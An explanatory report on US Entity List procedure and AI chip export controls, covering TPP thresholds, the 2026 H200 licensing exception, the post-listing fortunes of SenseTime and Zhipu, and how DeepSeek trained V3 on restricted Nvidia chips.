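# The US Entity List, Chinese AI companies, and whether software efficiency defeats chip export controls

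## What the Entity List does and how AI chips are controlled

The Entity List is a register of foreign companies, research institutes, people and addresses that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, maintains it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial products, including those with military uses. When Commerce first published the list in 1997, it covered organisations that Washington suspected of helping foreign weapons programmes. BIS later widened the grounds for listing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008), and since 2019 it has added several Chinese artificial intelligence companies.

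An AI company's most important supply is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training produces a model by having computers process huge quantities of text, images or code and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 160 years, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. Inference takes far less compute per answer, but the total grows with the number of users.

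Washington restricts this supply in two ways, which people often confuse because both require a licence. The Entity List applies to named companies, whatever they are trying to buy, while the chip controls apply to certain chips for every buyer in China.

### How a company gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by Commerce, makes every decision about the list. State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also have seats. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedure in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these departments can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all the members agree to wait. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but it must be unanimous to remove one or change the terms of its entry.

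If the four permanent members vote, three can add a company to the list, but removing it takes all four. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President, so a lone holdout can be overruled. The company itself cannot use this appeals process.

The legal standard for listing a company is modest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts also use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" for what a police officer needs before stopping someone in the street. The regulation's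 examples include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing an American inspection of where goods ended up, but other grounds are possible. Foreign policy interests expressly include the protection of human rights. A company can also qualify through no act of its own, for instance if its government persistently refuses to let inspectors in. The only firm exclusion is for US persons.

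The procedure doesn't give the company a warning or a hearing before the vote. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets BIS change its regulations, including by adding companies to the list, without advance notice and public comment. A company with a month's warning could use it to stockpile, but without one, it can answer the allegations only after its suppliers have stopped shipping. It can then write to the committee's chair asking for removal or a change of terms. The departments vote on the request under the same unanimity rule, and the EAR allow no appeal of their decision. The committee also reviews the whole list once a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

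The committee's decision clears an entry for publication, but the supplement sets no deadline for BIS to publish it. DeepSeek's listing has been cleared but not published. BIS can also skip publication and write privately to a supplier to say that shipments to a particular customer now need a licence. These "is informed" letters have much the same effect as a listing, but only on the suppliers who receive them.

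### What a listing forbids, and to whom

A listing binds anyone, anywhere, who might supply the listed company, but imposes no duty on the company as such. Each entry states which items need a licence. For most Chinese AI companies, that is everything "subject to the EAR", which covers goods located in the United States, American-made goods wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. Even an ordinary office laptop that a shop could otherwise ship to Beijing with no paperwork from BIS needs a licence once the buyer is on the list.

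The licence requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or final user, so an exporter that sells through an unlisted distributor still needs a licence if the goods end up with the listed firm. In the section of the EAR that governs the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security also rules out almost all licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to make routine shipments without applying for a licence.

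A second column states how BIS will treat licence applications. For Chinese AI companies it usually reads "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Some entries have a softer policy of case-by-case review for particular goods. Suppliers can still apply, so a licence requirement is not formally an embargo, but many will not bother when there is a presumption of denial.

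The list's reach outside America depends on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. The rule has several versions, each with its own test of what the product is and where it is going. On the Entity List, a numbered footnote beside a company's name shows whether one of the broader versions applies to that company.

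Footnote 4 is the important one for AI. Suppose a Korean firm designs an ordinary networking chip, too weak to fall under any control on AI chips, and has it made in Taiwan for a Chinese company. To find out whether the chip needs an American licence, the seller has to work through the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security lays down in section 734.9 of the EAR:

1. Did the chip come from a plant that uses American-derived equipment? The test covers any equipment "essential" to production, including testing machines, if that equipment is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. Since practically every advanced chip plant has machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, the answer is nearly always yes.
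2. Does the seller know that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, or that the chip will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders? Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot simply avoid asking.

If both answers are yes, the Korean seller needs a US licence, even though the product has never been in the United States. If the Chinese company were on the list without a footnote, the seller could send it the same chip without a US licence.

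The other footnotes follow the same pattern but have different targets. Footnote 1 was written for the telecoms company Huawei and, like footnote 4, covers any type of product, though it leaves some licence exceptions open. Footnote 3 deals with Russian and Belarusian military users. Footnote 5 dates from December 2024 and covers only certain chipmaking machines, as a table of the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) shows. Footnote 5 poses little direct risk to an AI developer that buys chips rather than making them, but footnote 4 can cut such a developer off from foreign factories.

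BIS has applied footnote 4 in batches. In October 2022 it widened the foreign-product restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the list. A year later it added 13 entities involved in AI, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) could no longer freely send chips to the listed parties, wherever the foundries were located. This restriction is close to the worst effect a listing can have on a company that designs chips but owns no factory.

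### What a listing leaves alone

Section 744.11 covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It does not cover transactions in the other direction, so an American may buy a listed company's products, pay for its services, hold its shares, install its app and download its open weights (model parameters published for anyone to run). The regulation does not expressly grant these freedoms, and other laws can remove them. Treasury rules, for example, restrict some American investment in Chinese AI developers whether or not Commerce has listed them.

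Buying a listed company's software is not an export, but a customer who sends the company unpublished technical files so that it can adapt the product is exporting technology and needs a licence.

The EAR also exclude most published software and technology, so a listed Chinese company can still read American research papers, use open-source programming tools and download American open-weight models. This matters for whether efficient software can replace missing chips, because the controls never covered the published part of that software.

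The Entity List differs sharply in legal effect from other American blacklists, though newspaper reports often treat them as interchangeable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) has described it as one of several list-based tools.

| List | Kept by | Main effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Suppliers need a licence to send the company items subject to the EAR | Buying from it, investing in it, using its products |
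| 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | Defense | The Pentagon may not contract with the company | Exports to it, private trade, investment |
| Specially Designated Nationals list | Treasury | Freezes assets within US reach; Americans may not deal with the company | Very little |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | Americans may not buy its publicly traded securities | Exports to it, buying its products |

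The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list, named after a section of the defence act for 2021, in June 2026. The list's ban on direct Pentagon contracts took effect at the end of that month, and a wider ban on goods and services that reach the Pentagon through other suppliers follows in June 2027. For a company with no Pentagon business, the damage is mostly to its reputation. A company can be on several of these lists at once and is then subject to the effects of each.

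### The controls that cover every buyer in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) changed the position of Chinese AI companies more than any single listing has. Until that October, a Chinese company outside the Entity List and with no military connection could order Nvidia's best processors like anyone else. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to any destination in China. A foreign direct product rule specific to such chips extended this requirement to those made in Taiwan. It now also covers chips sent to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, such as a subsidiary in Malaysia.

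The rule needed some way of saying which chips were advanced. The measure now in use is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what an AI chip does all day. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each one as two operations. Their data sheets have already done that doubling, so in practice one takes the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the bit length. For the H100, at 8 bits:

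1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The result at 16 bits is the same, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. That is the point of including bit length, as otherwise a manufacturer could make a chip look faster or slower by choosing the precision. (The calculation uses the speed for ordinary "dense" arithmetic. Data sheets often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers.)

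The first version of the control also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China chips with slower links and almost the same arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test in October 2023. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest tier at a TPP of 4,800, a third of the H100's score. Smaller chips can also fall under it if their density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is high enough. A lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

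Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market around those numbers. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20 scores 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, also just below the limit. The H20's score is 15 per cent of the H100's.

TPP does not measure memory speed, though. Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed during inference, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's. A control based on TPP alone therefore restricts training more than inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which closed this gap for a few months.

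### The H200 exception

In January 2026 the policy loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for China but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a TPP of 21,000, and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. With figures from the manufacturers' data sheets, the limits fall like this:

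| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip falls only 80 points below the first limit, so officials seem to have chosen which products to allow and then set the limits to fit them. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is still subject to the presumption of denial.

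Case-by-case review requires the exporter to certify that it meets a long list of conditions. It must show that the Chinese order will not delay deliveries to American customers or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to users in the United States, measured by total processing performance (TPP). An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, and the exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the names of any Chinese users who will access the chips over a network. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the change in a bureau statement, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

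The testing condition also subjects the chips to a US duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States, and on the day he signed it, President Trump's proclamation put a 25 per cent duty on chips that pass through the country in this way. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, interpreted the two measures together as carrying out Trump's December 2025 promise to allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China avoid the duty but don't qualify for the exception. The law firm Covington noted in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers inside China all remain under the presumption of denial.

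The trade that followed was short. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Alibaba's approval illustrates how little the 1260H list has to do with exports. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast.

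At least part of the obstacle was the Chinese government, which has restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be only a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong. Chinese chip shortages in late 2026 are therefore hard to attribute purely to American controls.

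Congress was also moving towards stricter rules. Lawmakers had been trying since at least July to add three bills to the annual defence act, despite objections from Beijing (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). All three were in the House's final version by 9 December, when The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the act within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require sellers to build in a way to check a chip's location. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment of the kind sold by the Dutch company ASML. A similar effort failed the year before, after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support.

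The Overwatch ban would have limited effect at first because BIS already reviews licence applications for Blackwell chips with a presumption of denial. But it would stop a president from relaxing that policy, as Trump did for the H200. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the H200 would stay under case-by-case review.

### What a listing adds

Adding a Chinese company to the Entity List is nearly redundant for the very best chips, because every Chinese company already needs a licence for advanced chips. An exporter who applied to send B200s to China would face a presumption of denial whether or not the buyer was on the list.

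The rules for the H200 treat listed and unlisted companies differently. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that no Entity List company is a party to the sale, so an application to sell to a listed company faces the presumption of denial. The exporter must also certify that no listed company will get remote access to the chips. If Alibaba installed licensed H200s in its Chinese data centres and rented them out, an unlisted start-up could use them, provided its name went to BIS, but a listed one could not. Cloud providers must also promise not to give listed companies remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, which on its face would cover a finished AI model.

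The value of staying off the list has therefore changed with chip policy. For the first year of the chip controls, an unlisted company could still buy Nvidia's slower-linked chips without a licence, while a listing could block those purchases. The October 2023 revision then cut off access to chips with that much computing power for listed and unlisted companies alike. From then until January 2026 a listing made less difference, though it could still prevent a company from buying the weaker H20, which others were free to buy until April 2025. The January rule restored access to the more powerful chips for unlisted companies only. Beijing's restrictions have since largely blocked those purchases, but a listed company would gain nothing if Beijing lifted them.

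Besides advanced chips, an AI data centre needs general-purpose processors, memory, network switches and a great deal of licensed software, whether it uses Huawei's AI chips or Nvidia's. An unlisted Chinese company can buy most of this from American suppliers without an export licence. A listed company has to find Chinese or other foreign substitutes, and if its listing carries footnote 4, many of the foreign ones need an export licence too. The effect depends on the business. A developer that rents its computers and writes its own software might hardly be affected, while a company that designs its own chips could suddenly lose its manufacturer.

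A listing also has gaps that a determined company can look for. It applies to the legal entity that BIS names, and the Affiliates Rule, which would extend it to companies at least half owned by listed ones, is suspended. A listing restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, but a company that rents a foreign data centre's chips over a network receives none of the hardware. BIS addressed this gap with a separate rule in November 2026.

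## What happened to SenseTime and Zhipu after they were listed

Commerce added SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, to the Entity List in October 2019. Zhipu, which develops large language models (systems that generate text and computer code), followed in January 2025. SenseTime stood to lose access to Nvidia's best processors while its Chinese rivals kept theirs. By the time Zhipu was listed, the chip controls of October 2022 had already removed most of that access for its rivals.

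Both companies have since sold shares in Hong Kong and publish accounts, so readers can check their accounts for signs of damage. It is harder to tell whether the Entity List caused any damage, because Commerce did not choose the companies at random, and the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT disrupted the whole Chinese AI industry in the same years.

### The Xinjiang listings of October 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese parties to the list on one day. Twenty were police bodies: the public security bureau of the Xinjiang region, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The End-User Review Committee tied them to "repression,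 mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It gave the same short explanation for all eight companies and did not say what any of them had sold to the police.

Suppliers now needed a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS would presume denial except for a few kinds of safety equipment, such as gear that protects against chemical agents, which it would review case by case. SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek were also among the 28 organisations that BIS brought under footnote 4 in October 2022, so suppliers then needed a licence for many foreign-made goods too.

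Baker McKenzie observed that SenseTime's listing seemed to be the first time BIS had used the Entity List against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR. The US government objected to surveillance, and any slowing of Chinese AI research was a side effect. The listing would arguably have worked if SenseTime had stopped selling to the Xinjiang police, even if the company had kept growing.

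### Chips, shares and sales after 2019

American universities reacted quickly, although the list does not in itself ban joint research. Within days the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime because of the listing, according to a Bloomberg report cited by WorldECR (2019). MIT ended its agreement with iFlytek the following February.

Listed companies kept more access to chips than the licence policy would suggest. In its 2021 share prospectus, SenseTime treated the listing as binding only on its Beijing subsidiary, which left the group's other companies free to buy. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that SenseTime had used subsidiaries to obtain restricted components. SenseTime told the newspaper that it complied with trade law. The newspaper also reported that iFlytek was renting time on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.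 One Shanghai cloud company charged $10 an hour for eight A100s.

A month later SenseTime announced that its computing platform had 27,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, and a year after that it reported 45,000. These totals include both Nvidia and Chinese chips, and both old and new purchases. Still, SenseTime probably couldn't have assembled that many if the listing had cut off its supply. It now has Chinese alternatives as well. Gao (2026), in *AI进化速递*, reports that more than ten chip companies had adapted their hardware to SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B model by the day of its release in November 2026.

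SenseTime had more trouble raising money. It was about to sell shares in Hong Kong in December 2021 when the US Treasury put it on the list of Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies, whose securities Americans may not buy. SenseTime postponed the sale because of this list, which is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List. It then excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

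Other companies on the Entity List had mixed results when they tried to float. Megvii applied in Hong Kong six weeks before Commerce added it to the list. It let that application lapse, then applied in Shanghai and withdrew in 2024. Yitu abandoned its attempt to float in Shanghai in 2021. But CloudWalk, another facial-recognition company, floated there in 2022, two years after it joined the Entity List, so Chinese stock exchanges were evidently willing to accept a company on the list.

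Sales are the hardest to read. The companies' accounts give these revenues, in billions of yuan:

| Year | SenseTime | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.85 | 7.92 |
| 2019 | 3.03 | 10.08 |
| 2020 | 3.45 | 13.02 |
| 2021 | 4.70 | 18.31 |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 18.82 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 19.65 |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 23.34 |

Commerce listed iFlytek and SenseTime on the same day and the same terms, so the listing alone cannot explain why their revenues later differed so much. By 2024 iFlytek's revenue was 2.3 times its 2019 level, while SenseTime's was up by only a quarter, having fallen sharply after 2021.

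SenseTime's revenue fell by 0.89 billion yuan in 2022, and its accounts suggest a domestic cause. Revenue from its "smart city" business, which sells camera software mainly to local governments, fell by 1.04 billion yuan, from 2.14 billion in 2021 to 1.10 billion in 2022, more than the company's entire decline. The customers were Chinese, and SenseTime blamed the pandemic. The listing could have had some effect, for instance by making components more expensive, but any such effect is too small to see in these figures.

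### The listings of January and March 2025

The committee had objected to the use of SenseTime's products, but it objected to Zhipu's research itself. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) named Zhipu and nine related companies on the ground that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The committee published no example of a military project.

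Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It predicted that the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large language models for itself.

Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) brought in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute known as BAAI, and six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. Commerce had listed the parent, Inspur Group, in 2023, but the rules then left out its subsidiaries, as the newsletter Sinocism pointed out. The terms varied:

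| Who | When | Stated ground | Licence policy | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, iFlytek and six other companies | October 2019 | Surveillance and repression in Xinjiang | Presumption of denial, with a few exceptions | Added for several in October 2022 |
| Zhipu and nine related companies | January 2025 | AI research that helps the Chinese military | Presumption of denial | No |
| BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom | March 2025 | Seeking American items for military purposes; AI models and chips for defence | Presumption of denial | Yes |
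| Six Inspur subsidiaries | March 2025 | Supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial | Yes |

Zhipu's listing was relatively lenient because it did not include footnote 4. The Inspur subsidiaries face a policy of denial, under which regulators are supposed to reject even strong licence applications.

BAAI condemned its listing and asked Washington to reverse it. In its defence, it said that it publishes its research and takes part in international discussions on AI safety, as Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. That doesn't quite answer the charge, which was about buying American items and developing models and chips for defence, because an institute can do those things and still publish its work.

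### How Zhipu gets its computing power

Zhipu buys hardly any computers. Its capital spending fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. (Knowledge Atlas Technology is Zhipu's registered name. Abroad it calls itself Z.ai.) The company needed much more compute in 2025, but it switched from mainly leasing equipment, which its accounts treat as capital spending, to mainly buying computing as a service from companies that own the machines.

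Zhipu attributed the change to rapid growth in demand and did not mention the Entity List. Still, the change is what one would expect of a company on the list, since leasing a server transfers hardware and selling computing time does not. The arrangement makes Zhipu dependent on its suppliers, and it names this dependence among its main business risks.

Zhipu's own accounts of GLM-5, the model it released in February 2026, don't name the maker of the graphics processors used in training, although many news sites reported that the model was trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The accounts do describe custom code that helps GLM models run on Chinese chips by hiding the delays in fetching data from memory and passing it between processors. Zhipu said this made inference as efficient as on top international chips.

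In January 2026, Zhipu and Huawei announced that GLM-Image, an image generator much smaller than Zhipu's main language models, had been trained entirely on Ascend chips. I think the claim that the main language models were trained on Ascend remains unproven. Training is also harder on weaker chips than answering users' requests, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually during training, while a data centre can divide requests among separate groups of chips.

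There is better evidence that Zhipu serves its users on Chinese hardware. By August 2026 it had switched on more than 50,000 additional Chinese AI chips to meet demand for inference, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). Later that month the company announced that a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), from the state news site China.org.cn. The announcement covered only running the model, though some readers thought it covered training too.

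Before the launch, Zhipu had tested GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha on two international platforms for developers. Users there processed more than 60 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with the model, which ran on Chinese chips. Foreign customers can therefore use a listed company's model without sending the company any hardware. They can also download the weights from the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, an American site, and run that model themselves.

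### Zhipu's finances

Zhipu continued to attract investors after Commerce added it to the Entity List, and the move may even have encouraged some of them. By the end of March 2025, state-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had agreed to invest about 1.8 billion yuan. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, almost exactly a year after it was added to the Entity List, and raised about HK$5 billion. The offer price valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin Global (2025).

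Zhipu's shares rose from their offer price of HK$116.20 in January to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June, when the company's value passed HK$1 trillion (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). By the end of August they had fallen to HK$1,195, still ten times the offer price. In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion more, including some $2 billion from new shares (TechNode, 2026, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*). It also plans a second listing, in Shanghai, to raise 15 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion according to Caixin Global (2026).

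Zhipu needs the money because it makes large losses. In 2025 it took in 724 million yuan and spent 3.18 billion on research and development, or 4.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was 954 million yuan, five times as much as in the first half of 2025. Its online platform, where developers pay for access to its models, brought in 86.5 per cent of that revenue. A year earlier, most of its revenue had come from installing models on customers' own computers.

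*营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reviews Zhipu's half-year results. The platform's gross margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6 per cent. Zhipu's net loss narrowed to 2.07 billion yuan, but its adjusted loss, which excludes share awards and accounting changes in the value of financial instruments, widened from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. Management was more excited about August, when monthly revenue reached about $133 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half.

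None of this clearly shows that being listed hurt either company. Export law gives the United States few ways to pressure a company whose main suppliers and investors are Chinese and whose product is delivered over the internet.

### Zhipu against its unlisted rivals

A fairer test compares Zhipu with Chinese developers that Commerce has not listed, such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. DeepSeek can be included in this group because BIS has not published its listing.

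Zhipu ran short of compute in 2026, though this would point to the listing as the cause only if other companies had not run short too. Zhipu told shareholders that demand had exceeded supply since February, and by its March results it was charging 83 per cent more for access to its models than at the end of 2025. It also restricted sales of its coding subscription until the end of July, then reopened them at a higher price.

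But companies that weren't on the Entity List had the same problem. MiniMax also raised prices because of strong demand and limited computing capacity, according to Caixin Global. In August DeepSeek increased the peak price of its V4-Pro model from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million tokens of output. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (Lü, 2026) gives prices of 28 yuan for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 100 yuan for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Price is a poor guide to cost when all the companies are losing money, but Zhipu was clearly not charging more than its rivals to make up for being on the list.

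Zhipu's models have remained competitive. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). On Code Arena, a ranking of models by how well they build web pages, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 placed higher.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Zhipu kept the underlying 753-billion-parameter model and improved it through longer post-training, in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Zhipu reported that this raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, from 46.2 to 66.9. On GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, GLM-5.3 scored 1,769, against 1,682 for Kimi K3, a model with nearly four times as many parameters. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading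 American models on some tests, including Zhipu's own coding test, where it scored 34.5 per cent at its highest setting and Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5 per cent.

One sign of a possible delay is that Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July, while Zhipu's first model of about that size, GLM-5.5, was not due until December. This may reflect a shortage of training compute that the listing made worse, or equally a choice, since Zhipu argued in August that its existing model had plenty of room to improve. Its next release, GLM-5.4, arrived on 23 November and runs the same set of layers several times. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (Luo, 2026) reported Zhipu's claim that this brought GLM-5.4 to the level of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The company had not published benchmark results when TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026)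 came out.

Other Chinese developers also had a slow autumn. As a group, Chinese developers had gone more than three months without a major release and were short of both compute and funding, according to Kuai Keji's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026). The funding shortage did not extend to DeepSeek, which was raising at least $12 billion in October, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). That was more than twice what Zhipu had raised the month before.

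This comparison is enough to reject the prediction that a leading Chinese developer would no longer be among the leaders after being listed. It can't detect a modest effect, such as a delay of a few months or a 20 per cent rise in the cost of compute. Zhipu is a single company, and Commerce listed it because its research was advanced, so it would probably have done well anyway. Its success also doesn't show that chip controls are harmless, because every company in the comparison was subject to them, and any damage they did would have held back Zhipu and its rivals alike.

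Unlisted companies are an imperfect comparison because a listing can harm them too. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used supply-relationship records to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with those whose customers had not. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million per supplier on average and $130 billion in total.

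The study measures the cost to American sellers, so it does not show how much research or revenue the Chinese buyers lost. If suppliers also became less willing to supply Moonshot or MiniMax after Commerce listed Zhipu, comparing the three would understate the harm from the listing. The March 2025 listings could have a similar effect, because unlisted developers buy servers from Inspur.

The clearest harm to Zhipu so far is its exclusion from the H200 exception. Several big Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 158 million per company. If the 100,000 Chinese chips behind GLM-5.3-Flash are similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has a TPP of roughly 5,000, their combined TPP is about 500 million. One company's allotment of H200s would have added almost a third to that capacity.

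## How DeepSeek trained a strong model on restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou-based developer of large language models, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before Washington restricted them, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well as the leading American models of that year, and said it cost $5.576 million to train. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

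DeepSeek was not on the Entity List, so only the chip controls restricted it. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the model's hardware, explains that the H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, but its links to other chips in a server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek was also short of chips. Its network could in theory have connected 16,384, but it installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

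### Using a small part of the model at a time

V3's biggest saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers (V3 has 61), and each token passes through them as a long list of numbers. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps to process every token. In a mixture of experts, most of a layer consists of separate blocks, the experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the procedure:

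1. A small component called a router compares the token with a stored profile of each of the layer's 256 experts and gives every expert a score.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, as does one shared expert that every token uses.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent, to process each token. This keeps the computation per token close to that of a much smaller model, while V3 can still draw on all 671 billion parameters across different tokens.

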